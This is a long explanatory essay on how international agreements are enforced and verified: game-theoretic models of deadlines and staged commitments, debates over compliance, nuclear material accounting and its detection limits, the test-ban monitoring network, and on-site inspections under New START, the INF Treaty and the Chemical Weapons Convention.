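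When power is shifting, patience can even make conflict more likely. Powell's declining state attacks only if it cares enough about the years in which it will be weaker. Tingley tested this in *The Dark Side of the Future*, a laboratory study with paid participants. One player proposed how to divide a resource, and if the other refused, both paid a cost and a lottery gave everything to one of them. The players' chances in the lottery changed between rounds. The more likely the game was to continue, the more often bargaining broke down, particularly once participants were experienced.

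Cooperation is also harder to sustain if the parties will have no dealings after the deadline. On the last day there is no future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Each foresees this and has no reason to cooperate the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Fearon attaches little importance to this problem, because small changes to the model, such as uncertainty about which day is the last, can restore cooperation. Neighbouring states will in any case keep dealing with each other after 1 January. The problem is more serious for a one-time exchange between parties with little other business.

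### Steps, deposits and early checks

One substitute for late punishment is to divide the promised act into smaller steps, each conditional on the other side's last step. Suppose the government loses 30 by closing the plant, gains 40 from the neighbour's withdrawal, and gains 20 from good relations afterwards. If the neighbour withdraws all its troops first, the government can keep the plant open, which avoids the loss of 30 and forfeits only the 20 from good relations.

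Now suppose both sides perform in ten equal steps, with the neighbour always going first. If the government stops after the neighbour's first step, it saves 30 but loses the rest of the withdrawal, worth 36, and good relations, worth 20. If it stops at the last step, it saves 3 and loses 20. The government therefore does better by continuing at every step, and the neighbour never has more than a tenth of its withdrawal at risk. Without the value of good relations, the government would skip its last step. The neighbour would foresee this and withhold its own last step, and the same reasoning could then prevent each earlier step.

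START I used a version of this method, with interim limits after three and five years and final limits after seven. But each step has to reduce the danger. If the government removes its spare machines first and keeps the essential ones until the tenth step, the neighbour will have withdrawn almost all its troops while the plant can still produce a weapon.

When the parties cannot divide the act into steps, they can add a deposit held by a third party. In the example without steps, a deposit of just over 10 would remove the temptation, provided the government were sure to lose it for breaking the agreement. Unlike the threat to end cooperation, a deposit can work even if the parties expect no future dealings.

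In January 1981, the United States and Iran used a third party to exchange 52 American hostages for frozen Iranian assets. Neither government trusted the other enough to act first. Algeria's central bank therefore held nearly $8 billion in an account at the Bank of England, and the money could be released only after Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran. Each side had to trust Algeria, which had little to gain from cheating either. But money is a weak safeguard against a violation that could decide a war, because no government would deposit as much as it might gain by cheating.

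The parties can also check progress before the due date, while the neighbour still has something to withhold. Closing a plant takes preparation: engineers must drain tanks, disconnect equipment and arrange for someone to take the material. If detecting a failure, agreeing on it and imposing sanctions takes 12 weeks, the first important step must be due by 9 October for a response to take effect by 1 January. Missing a step must itself count as a breach of the agreement, or the government can say in October that it still has until January. The steps should also be hard to fake and should commit the government to closure, as cutting up a machine does more than submitting a plan to cut it up.

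### A long future makes bargaining harder

Before states can enforce an agreement, they have to choose its terms. Fearon shows that the patience that helps with enforcement can delay this choice. In his model, two states prefer either of two possible deals to none, but each prefers a different one, and they hold out until one gives in. If the agreement will last, a state benefits from its preferred deal for many years, so that deal is worth waiting for. Patient states also mind the wait less.

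Let x and y be what state 1 would receive each year under its better and worse deals. When the states do not settle at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

With x = 1, y = 0, both costs at 5 and r = 0.1, the expected delay is one year, and the states have about a 63% chance of agreeing within that year. Halving r to 0.05 doubles the expected delay to two years. It would also double the longest detection delay at which an agreement could hold.

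The result depends partly on having only two possible deals. Fearon acknowledges that in such models, states usually agree at once if they can offer compromises freely and know each other's interests. If they are unsure of those interests, long standoffs remain possible. He also finds that states settle faster when the benefits of cooperation will last only a short time, because the terms matter less.

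Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. The Soviet Union rejected on-site inspection, which it expected the United States to use for spying, and American officials argued that arms limits were unenforceable without it. But Fearon thinks disagreement over terms mattered more than the monitoring problem. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles expected to get better terms by waiting. Satellites solved much of the monitoring problem in the 1960s, yet the two sides still argued at length over which missiles to count and how many each could have. The case fits the theory but does not test it, since Fearon had no direct measure of how much either government valued the future.

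Trade talks give some evidence on deadlines for the bargaining itself. Fearon reports that deadlines set by the negotiators were largely useless. In the Kennedy Round, the major concessions came in May 1967, just before the negotiating authority Congress had granted the American government expired. The administration had not asked for an extension. In the later Uruguay Round, the negotiators let such deadlines pass three times while the United States and the European Community argued over farm subsidies.

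### Do states keep promises because of enforcement?

The model treats a breach as a calculated decision. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that most breaches are not deliberate in this way. A treaty may be ambiguous, a government may lack the capacity to carry it out, or social and economic conditions may change beyond its control. They argue that the appropriate response is then to clarify the rule or help the government. They consider sanctions too costly and too hard to organise to be of much use.

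They give three reasons to expect compliance without threats. Governments cannot reassess the advantages and disadvantages of every treaty each day, so officials follow the existing rule unless someone makes a strong case for breaking it. A treaty also reflects the interests of its parties, because each has negotiated over it at home and abroad. Before the talks on the 1985 Vienna Convention, which set up cooperation to protect the ozone layer, the State Department had to clear the American position with two other departments and a long list of agencies. Officials who have shaped an agreement this way are less likely to want to break it. Finally, the norm that states must obey their treaties gives officials a sense of legal obligation.

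Chayes and Chayes call the belief that states generally keep their agreements an assumption, and doubt that anyone could verify it. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait, for example, but consistently respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh those facts against each other.

A high rate of compliance might prove little about enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compare treaties to the pieces a school orchestra chooses. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. States may likewise keep most of their treaties because they sign ones that require little of them. Downs and colleagues therefore look at an agreement's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without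 it.

A model of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement illustrates the argument. As the agreed tariff cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. Threatening to return to high tariffs for two periods is enough to enforce a 5% cut. The largest sustainable cut is 37.19%, and it requires a threat to end cooperation forever. These figures depend on the chosen payoffs and a discount rate of about 5% per period, but the pattern matches the missile example, where a larger temptation required a much longer punishment.

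The historical evidence is less clear. Downs and colleagues argue that American–Soviet arms control did little to change either side's weapons policy, which would explain why compliance needed so little enforcement. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention that members of the international whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Fearon objects that shallow agreements do not show that weak enforcement prevented deeper ones. If it had, leaders would have known that they were missing a much better deal and would have looked for ways to enforce one. He finds only limited evidence of this in the early Cold War.

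The INF Treaty is a useful test because it demanded a lot by a fixed deadline. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by the 1991 deadline, under intrusive inspection but without predefined penalties. This suggests that states can carry out a demanding promise without formal sanctions. However, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reduce the Soviet military burden anyway, so the treaty may have been shallower, in Downs and colleagues' sense, than the number of missiles implies.

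For deadline commitments, the warning about shallow promises matters more than the general record of compliance. Most treaties require officials to continue a routine or make a modest change, and habit helps them do so. A government that must give up a valuable weapons plant on 1 January has to act against both habit and a strong interest. Compliance with easier treaties gives little reason to expect that it will give up the plant without penalties.

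### Whether penalties discourage states from joining

Penalties could still defeat their purpose if they kept states out of agreements. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015), in *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, tested this on 95 Americans with an average of 22 years' experience in government, business or interest groups concerned with trade. They included former members of Congress and senior trade officials. Each read about a proposed trade agreement. Half, chosen at random, read that an independent mechanism would promptly take away some of the benefits from any country that broke the rules, and the rest read that the treaty had no formal punishment.

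Participants stated how likely they were to sign, then answered again after learning that there was a 50% chance that the United States would be unable to comply. The share who put their chance of signing above 60% fell from 64% to 37%, and the average chance fell by about 15 percentage points. The drop was only about three points larger with the punishment mechanism than without it, and this difference was not statistically significant. Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that officials dislike making false promises even when nobody can formally punish them.

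They also asked participants to choose 20 times between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60 days. Participants who were more willing to wait reacted more strongly to the risk of default, with a further drop of about 11 points between the least and most patient. This is consistent with a concern for reputation or later retaliation, although the experiment could not separate these from a sense of obligation. All participants had also read that failing to comply could damage their country's credibility, which may have brought the concern to mind.

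The finding about formal penalties is less certain than the one about default. With 95 participants, the margin of error allows for an extra drop of about 12 points from the punishment mechanism, nearly as large as the effect of the default risk itself. The scenario was a trade agreement with moderate penalties, and officials might react differently to a security treaty under which their country could lose a weapons programme. In earlier research, Hafner-Burton and colleagues found that an enforcement mechanism made participants more willing to join before they heard of any risk that their own country would default. Penalties also bind the other parties, so a negotiator who drops them to attract more signatories may make the agreement less attractive to states that intend to comply.

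## Declarations, accounting and remote monitoring

The threat of retaliation deters a breach only if the other side would discover it in time, and much of the work of detection happens before an inspector arrives. A government declares what it owns, plant operators keep accounts that outsiders can audit, and other states watch with satellites and ground sensors. For the weapons plant, these measures determine whether the neighbour learns of a restart in days or in months, and whether it knows how much material should be there.

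### The baseline declaration

Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers every six months, gave each missile and bomber its own identification number, and notified each other of changes. Detailed lists like these are useful because others can check individual entries. A missile whose number is not on the list, or which is found at the wrong base, is evidence of a breach even if nobody knows how many missiles Russia has in total.

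A state can evade later checks by leaving something out of its first declaration, as Libya did. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared a stock of mustard agent. After Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, the new government declared a further stock that his officials had left out.

Overstating a baseline can also help a cheater if the promise is a percentage cut. Suppose a state with 1,000 missiles declares 1,200 and promises to halve the number by a set date. It can then stop at 600, after destroying 400 missiles instead of 500. The other side would have to count the missiles at the start to detect this, because the state removes the 200 nonexistent missiles from its records along with the ones it destroys.

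Honest mistakes can also last for years. In March 2011 the operator of Genkai 3, a Japanese reactor, loaded it with fresh fuel containing 640 kilograms of plutonium. The reactor did not start up, so the fuel remained unused, but Japan left it out of its published plutonium figures for the end of both 2011 and 2012, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (2014). Those figures are separate from the accounts that IAEA inspectors check.

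### How nuclear accounting works

At a nuclear plant, the baseline becomes the first entry in a running account. The operator measures all the material in a defined area, which gives the opening inventory. It then records every addition, such as a delivery, and every removal, such as a shipment or measured waste. At the end of the period it measures everything again. The 2022 safeguards glossary of the IAEA calls the unexplained difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

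MUF = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, adds 800 kg and ships out 780 kg. Its books should then show 120 kg remaining. If the operator finds 112 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 8 kg.

In a store of sealed fuel rods, the operator only has to count objects, so material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. A plant that handles liquids and powders has to weigh and sample them, and some of the material sticks to the equipment. According to the campaign group WISE, officials found that plutonium missing at one Japanese fuel plant had built up as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it.

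The formula also shows why a false baseline does lasting damage. If the plant's owner really began with 150 kg and hid 50 kg, the declared opening and closing inventories are both 50 kg too low, and MUF is still 8 kg. Each closing inventory becomes the next period's opening inventory, so the omission carries forward indefinitely. The owner can take the hidden 50 kg at any time without creating a discrepancy.

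An owner with an accurate baseline has two main ways to hide a theft. It can take material and record honestly what is left, hoping the loss will pass for measurement error. Or it can falsify the records so that the books balance, in which case some containers will hold less than the amount on their labels. Inspectors therefore need to check the balance and make their own measurements of containers.

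### How much, how soon and how surely

The IAEA judges a loss of nuclear material by how close it would bring a state to a weapon. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for waste in manufacturing. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal weapon components. The table combines these figures with the detection goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need.

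| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make components | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another compound | same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

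The times assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they exclude transport and final assembly. Even so, the one-month goal is about three times as long as a state would need to make the components from stolen metal, so inspectors could meet the goal and still discover the theft after the components were finished. If the neighbour then needed six weeks to establish a breach and impose sanctions, its response would come even later.

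Inspectors rarely have time to measure every container, so they take a sample. The IAEA's formula for the number to check is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing a theft, and D is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to get a significant quantity. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, so a thief would need to empty four. Inspectors must check 88 cans for a 90% chance of picking at least one empty can, 32 for a 50% chance and 11 for a 20% chance. The IAEA uses all three levels, depending on the situation. But a patient thief could take 40 grams from every can instead. Any sample would then contain short cans, but each would be short by only 2%, and inspectors would need precise instruments to notice.

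### Why large plants are hard to account for

Measurement errors grow with the amount of material a plant handles, while the amount needed for a weapon stays the same. For a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% when the operator closes the material balance. The next table applies that 1% to a year's throughput and assumes that errors follow a normal distribution. Inspectors raise an alarm only if material unaccounted for (MUF) exceeds 2.33 standard errors, which would happen 1% of the time at a plant with no diversion.

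| Plutonium handled per year | Standard error | Alarm level | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss | Loss detected 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 2 kg | 4.7 kg | 95% | 7.2 kg |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 18.6 kg | 9% | 29 kg |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 186 kg | 1.3% | 289 kg |

In the example plant, which handles 800 kg a year, the missing 8 kg would not raise an alarm. At the largest plant, a thief could take enough material for several weapons with little risk that the annual balance would reveal the theft. Even if inspectors accepted a false-alarm rate of 5%, the highest that the 2001 glossary normally allows, they would have only about a 6% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss at the largest plant.

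Closing the balance every month would reduce the largest plant's standard error to about 6.7 kg per balance. The chance of detecting a sudden loss of 8 kg would rise to about 13%. But 12 tests a year, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, give an honest operator an 11% chance of at least one false alarm. A thief could also spread the theft over the year. Inspectors can add up the monthly differences to look for a trend, but averaging does not remove the error of an instrument that always reads slightly high or low.

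According to PNNL, an American national laboratory, the problem emerged in the late 1970s at the Barnwell plant in South Carolina, which could process five tonnes of fuel a day. Its throughput and measurement limits made the IAEA's detection goals hard to meet. *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002), by the campaign group Greenpeace, claimed that safeguards at Rokkasho, a plant designed to separate up to 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, would miss the theft of tens of kilograms annually. Greenpeace opposed the plant, but the IAEA's own error figure supports the claim for the annual balance. *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* concludes that states should forbid such plants unless there is highly credible assurance that inspectors would detect any significant theft.

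Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant shows how long an accounting discrepancy can remain unresolved. In January 2003 government scientists reported that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977. In April they attributed most of the gap to a calculation error and reduced it to 59 kg, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). That is under 1% of the 6.9 tonnes extracted, but more than seven significant quantities. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reported that the IAEA confirmed the measurement errors and remained confident that no material had been diverted. The agency could draw on its own measurements as well as the operator's records.

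### What seals and cameras add

Seals and cameras let inspectors rely on an earlier measurement. Once inspectors have measured a container, they can close it with a seal that shows if anyone has opened it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they need not remeasure the contents. Simple seals are single-use and carry a unique number and surface pattern. Electronic seals continuously check a loop of optical fibre and log each time someone opens it. Cameras and radiation detectors at doorways cover the periods between visits and might detect a theft too small to affect the plant's material balance.

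They can also shorten the detection delay. With inspections every six weeks, the weapons plant's neighbour needed 12 weeks to detect a restart and respond. If a camera sent pictures abroad each day, the total would fall to just over six weeks. That would be soon enough even if the plant's engineers learned to make the material for a weapon in ten weeks.

Camera surveillance works only if the pictures are genuine and keep arriving. The IAEA therefore encrypts the data, digitally authenticates which device it came from, and monitors whether the equipment is working. It can transmit data from a site only if the state agrees. A broken seal or failed camera does not prove theft, since a worker may have damaged the seal by accident, but inspectors then have to measure the material again. A seal can preserve only what inspectors knew when they attached it, so it cannot correct a false baseline.

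### Satellites and the 1972 agreements

A state's national technical means are its own satellites, sensors and other remote instruments for watching another state. They became the basis for verifying the first American–Soviet limits on long-range weapons, agreed in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement, meant to last five years, froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Together the two are often called SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them.

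Both contained the same three rules, which *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977) describes. Each side would use its national technical means to check compliance, in line with international law. Neither would interfere with the other's instruments, and neither would deliberately conceal things in ways that hindered checking. This was a considerable change, since Soviet spokesmen had called spying by satellite unlawful as late as 1960.

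The rules had gaps. Neither agreement defined national technical means, and the Soviet side had indicated informally that it considered flights by American U-2 spy planes espionage. The Soviet Union could later have argued that some other instrument was also unprotected. The ban on concealment exempted existing practices in building, assembling, converting and overhauling weapons, so a side that already did such work under cover could continue. According to Perry, Americans came to believe the Soviet Union took unfair advantage of this exemption.

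Satellites were good at counting large, fixed objects. A missile silo takes months to build and cannot be moved, while a spare missile can be stored in a warehouse. This helps explain why the interim agreement limited launchers instead of missiles. Perry judged that American instruments could generally confirm compliance with limits on numbers and could detect some changes in quality, such as a change in the size of a silo. They could not determine what some weapons could do. Americans disagreed about the capability of the Soviet Backfire bomber, and worried that the Soviet Union could quickly convert the SS-20, a mobile medium-range missile, to intercontinental range.

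Detection may come too late even when it is certain. Perry pointed out that a state could hide most of the development of a new weapon until its final testing and training. By then it might have deployed some of the weapons, and might gain as much from them as if nobody had noticed. A government that discovers a violation may also hesitate to publish its evidence, because this could show an opponent what its satellites can detect.

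### The test-ban network

The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban avoids that last problem by sharing its data with all the states that have signed the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs it through a preparatory commission, since the treaty is not yet in force. When complete, the network will have 337 facilities in 89 countries: 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Its four types of sensor, as CTBTO (2026) describes them, detect different traces of an explosion:

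- 170 seismic stations record shock waves in the ground.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for sound waves in the oceans.
- 60 infrasound stations detect sound in the air that is too low for people to hear.
- 80 radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and 40 of them are also meant to detect radioactive gases.

The first three types can detect a burst of energy and locate its source. The radionuclide stations can show that an explosion was nuclear, because a chemical explosion does not release the same radioactive material. Gases matter most for underground tests, since they can seep through rock that traps particles. By the end of 2025 the organisation had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories, about 91% of the total, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Only 26 of the 40 gas detectors had been certified. The report also warned that running equipment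 beyond its useful life was not viable.

The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, the latest in 2017, as NORSAR's *About the Treaty* notes. This is good evidence that it can detect tests of that size. It is weaker evidence that the network can detect small tests that a state tries to hide, because North Korea announced each test and always used the same site. A station in Canada detected radioactive gas from the 2006 test about two weeks later, but the network found none after the larger test in 2009.

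Robert Floyd, head of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, has put the detection threshold of its monitoring network at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly a thirtieth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Russian state news agency РИА Новости reported the figure in February 2026 in *В ОДВЗЯИ не подтвердили, что Китай испытывал ядерное оружие в 2020 году*. Stations can still record weaker events, but analysts may be unable to tell what caused them.

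Floyd gave the figure in response to an accusation by Christopher Yeaw, a US State Department official, that China had conducted a nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. Yeaw's evidence was a magnitude 2.75 signal that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded from about 720 kilometres away. He said the signal fitted neither mining nor an earthquake, according to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*. North Korea's first test, at just over magnitude 4, shook the ground roughly 20 times as strongly.

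Independent specialists were less sure. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors for nuclear tests, agreed the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and he thought a natural event was still possible. The CTBTO said its station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, and that these data alone could not establish the cause. It estimated that they were about 160 kilometres apart. Either they were separate events, which does not fit Yeaw's account of a single explosion, or one distant station could not locate such weak signals well. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

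A state can make a nuclear test harder to detect by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of a muffled test of the kind China allegedly conducts. The results may help analysts interpret future signals, but they cannot add to the data the station in Kazakhstan recorded in 2020.

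Once the treaty is in force, its members will be able to request an inspection of a suspicious site. The treaty needs nine more ratifications to enter into force, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. China and the United States have signed but not ratified it.

### What remote monitoring cannot settle

Accounting covers only the places that a state has declared. If the government with the weapons plant built a second one in secret, the first plant's books could still balance. The IAEA's conclusions reflect this limit. According to Hiroshima for Peace, in the early 2020s the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 states, and for another 105 only that the declared material was. Satellites may spot an undeclared site, but only if it looks unusual from above. The discovery of secret nuclear work in the early 1990s led the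 IAEA to seek wider rights of access, which became the Additional Protocol.

An alarm at a declared plant is often ambiguous too. Suppose one in 100 plant operators diverts 8 kg of plutonium in a given year, and each plant handles 800 kg. With the alarm rates in the table, only about one alarm in 12 would result from diversion, and the rest would be false alarms. If each plant handled only 200 kg, about half the alarms would result from diversion. An alarm alone would not justify sanctions in either case.

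Instruments also cannot show why something happened. A satellite may show steam rising from the weapons plant on 2 January, but the picture would look the same whether the government was making new material or safely draining the tanks. Sometimes the facts are clear, but the parties disagree about what was promised. In 1975 an American senator accused the Soviet Union of violating an understanding on missiles. According to Perry, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, doubted that the breach was real and thought the Soviet Union had violated only an American interpretation of a unilateral American statement.

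Explaining a discrepancy can also take a long time. The one at Tokai went back more than 25 years, while a state could turn stolen plutonium oxide into weapon components within three weeks. An agreement could therefore require a plant to stop work whenever its material unaccounted for (MUF) passes the alarm level, and to stay shut until inspectors have measured the material again. With one balance a year and a 1% false-alarm rate, a plant with no theft would have to stop about once a century. The rule would do little at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, because an 8 kg theft would almost never set off the alarm. Inspectors could verify that a plant of that size was closed much more easily than they could verify limits on its operation.

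## On-site inspection: access, numbers and deterrence

An inspector inside a weapons plant could probably answer within hours questions that satellite images leave open. But inspectors can go only where the agreement allows, and the host usually knows they are coming. The value of a visit therefore depends largely on how much warning the host gets and which areas it must let inspectors enter.

### Kinds of inspection

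A baseline inspection checks a state's first declaration, before anyone starts destroying the declared items. Routine inspections check that later declarations are still accurate. If the host gets only a day or two of warning, the visit is also a short-notice inspection. A challenge inspection responds to another party's suspicion and may go to a place the host never declared. In continuous inspection, inspectors live beside a site and watch it day and night.

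Treaties combine these methods. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors checked the baseline, watched the missiles being destroyed, confirmed that bases had closed, and made short-notice visits under a yearly quota. From July 1988, American teams carried out at least 452 inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For a commitment with a deadline, the visits that confirm destruction matter most, because they show whether the party has done what it promised.

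START I allowed each side a combined 15 visits a year to check updated data and inspect suspect sites. When one side announced a new facility, the other had 60 days to inspect it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This kept the baseline current as new sites opened.

### From notice to report under New START

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" visits to bases with missiles or bombers in service, and eight were "Type Two" visits to places such as storage depots and repair plants. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a guide for the US Senate, describes each step of an inspection.

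Suppose American inspectors want to check a Russian missile base. At least 32 hours before landing, they tell Russia when they will arrive, but not which base they want to see. Up to ten inspectors fly in, and Russian escorts examine their equipment. Within four hours of landing, the team leader names the base in writing. Russia then has one hour to freeze it, which means no missile may leave, no silo door may open and nobody may work on the warheads. Russia has 24 hours to bring the team to the base.

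The freeze matters more than the travel time. Russia knows about a day and a half ahead that inspectors are coming, but it has only an hour to move anything once it learns which base they will visit. If fewer than half of the base's deployed missiles are there, the team can choose another base or go home without using up a visit.

At the base, the escorts have an hour to give a safety briefing and hand over written figures, including the number of warheads on each missile. The team leader chooses one missile for a count only after this, so Russia must commit to a figure for every missile before it knows which one the inspectors will check. The Russians may put a separate cover over each warhead, and the inspectors count the covers. The inspectors can also use a radiation detector to confirm that an object Russia calls non-nuclear is non-nuclear, and they can look inside one launcher that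 Russia has declared empty.

The warhead count has no time limit, but the rest of the visit must end within 24 hours. The team leader then writes a report in English and Russian, listing what Russia declared and what the inspectors saw. The Americans can add anything they found ambiguous, and the Russians can add explanations. Only the hosts may take photographs, at the inspectors' request. The report contains facts and comments but no verdict on compliance, and each side signs it and keeps an original.

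Both sides used these rights heavily at first. By October 2012, about eight months into the treaty's second year, the United States had made 14 of its 18 visits and Russia 12, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

New START allowed fewer inspections than the 28 a year under START I. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that one Type One visit gathered information that had sometimes taken two visits under START I. The number of sites had also fallen from 70 to 35, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. If each Type One visit counts double, the new quota is equivalent to 28 visits a year to 35 sites, twice the old rate per site.

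The procedure still depended on the host country letting inspectors in. In January 2023, the United States announced that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing inspections, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* recounts. Three weeks later, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, three years before the treaty expired.

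### Living at the factory gate

The INF Treaty allowed each side to station up to 30 inspectors at one factory in the other's country. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the Americans chose a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets chose a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. Both missions began in July 1988 and lasted 13 years.

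Votkinsk was harder to monitor, because the plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and also worked on the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The Americans therefore installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railway car. It measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage, which, according to the Federation of American Scientists, showed whether an SS-20 was leaving the plant. The two governments needed further talks and technical changes before the machine came into use at the end of March 1990, about 21 months after the inspectors arrived.

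Continuous inspection almost eliminates the detection delay at the place it covers. If inspectors lived at the weapons plant's gate, its operators could not wait for a team to leave and then restart production in secret for six weeks. But gate inspection works better for missiles than for plutonium, because a missile needs a truck or a railway car, while a significant quantity of plutonium would fit in a small box. The inspectors would therefore need radiation detectors and probably access to the production hall.

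New START had no permanent monitors at factories. Instead, each side had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so that the other could watch by satellite. This was cheaper and less intrusive than permanent monitoring, but it offered weaker protection against a missile that left without notice.

### Access beyond the declared buildings

Under the basic safeguards agreement that the NPT requires, IAEA inspectors spend most of their time at agreed points in declared plants. Iraq showed the weakness of this approach by doing secret nuclear work at Tuwaitha, the same complex where the IAEA regularly inspected declared material. Iraq later obstructed inspectors through much of the 1990s.

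The Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997, requires states that accept it to declare more and gives inspectors more access. These states must also report on uranium mines, on nuclear fuel research that uses no nuclear material, and on factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to take samples at a place the state has not declared. A wipe from a wall or workbench may pick up particles of uranium or plutonium that cleaning has missed.

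The protocol does not allow inspectors to search anywhere at will. The IAEA is not allowed to check every declaration mechanically, and normally needs a question that the visit would help answer. If a state cannot provide access to an undeclared place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a nearby location or by other means. Disputes over these conditions can delay access while evidence disappears.

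More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it remains voluntary. Iran began applying it provisionally in 2016 under its nuclear deal with six powers, and stopped in February 2021. Inspectors therefore lost their wider access while Iran was expanding its enrichment work.

### The challenge inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a more forceful procedure on paper. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The convention's 41-member executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and needs a three-quarters majority of all its members, or 31 votes, to do so. As with the base-closure lists in the United States, the inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

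The inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. But the two sides can then negotiate the boundary of the site, and the state may delay access inside it for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive. In the slowest case, the inspectors enter about five days after the notice.

No request for a challenge inspection is publicly known since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, though its inspectors have carried out thousands of routine inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a great power as its patron. Syria, which Russia protected, is the obvious example, although Russia could not have gathered the 31 votes needed to block an inspection by itself. Its support would have mattered more if Syria had refused entry, or if the inspectors had found evidence of a violation and the matter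 had gone to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

A failed challenge inspection could also hurt the state that requested it. That state has to reveal which site it suspects, and perhaps how it found out. If the accused state cleans the site in five days and the inspectors find nothing, it can claim that the inspection cleared its name. It may then demand an inspection of its accuser.

Governments have often preferred milder methods. In 2021, 45 states used another part of the same article of the convention to put formal questions to Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, but they did not ask for an inspection.

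*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes a week after a chemical attack in Douma. An inspection would have avoided the risks of airstrikes based on disputed intelligence, but its success was far from certain. A fact-finding team from The Hague was already on its way to Douma with Syria's agreement, and it still took a week after arriving in the country to reach the site.

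Progress in Syria came after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In August 2025, the organisation's staff learned of undeclared items that might count as chemical weapons. They postponed a visit because Syria could not guarantee their safety. On 4 January 2026, the new authorities supplied the information the staff needed, according to OPCW (2026). The team then visited with the government's cooperation, and no one used the challenge procedure.

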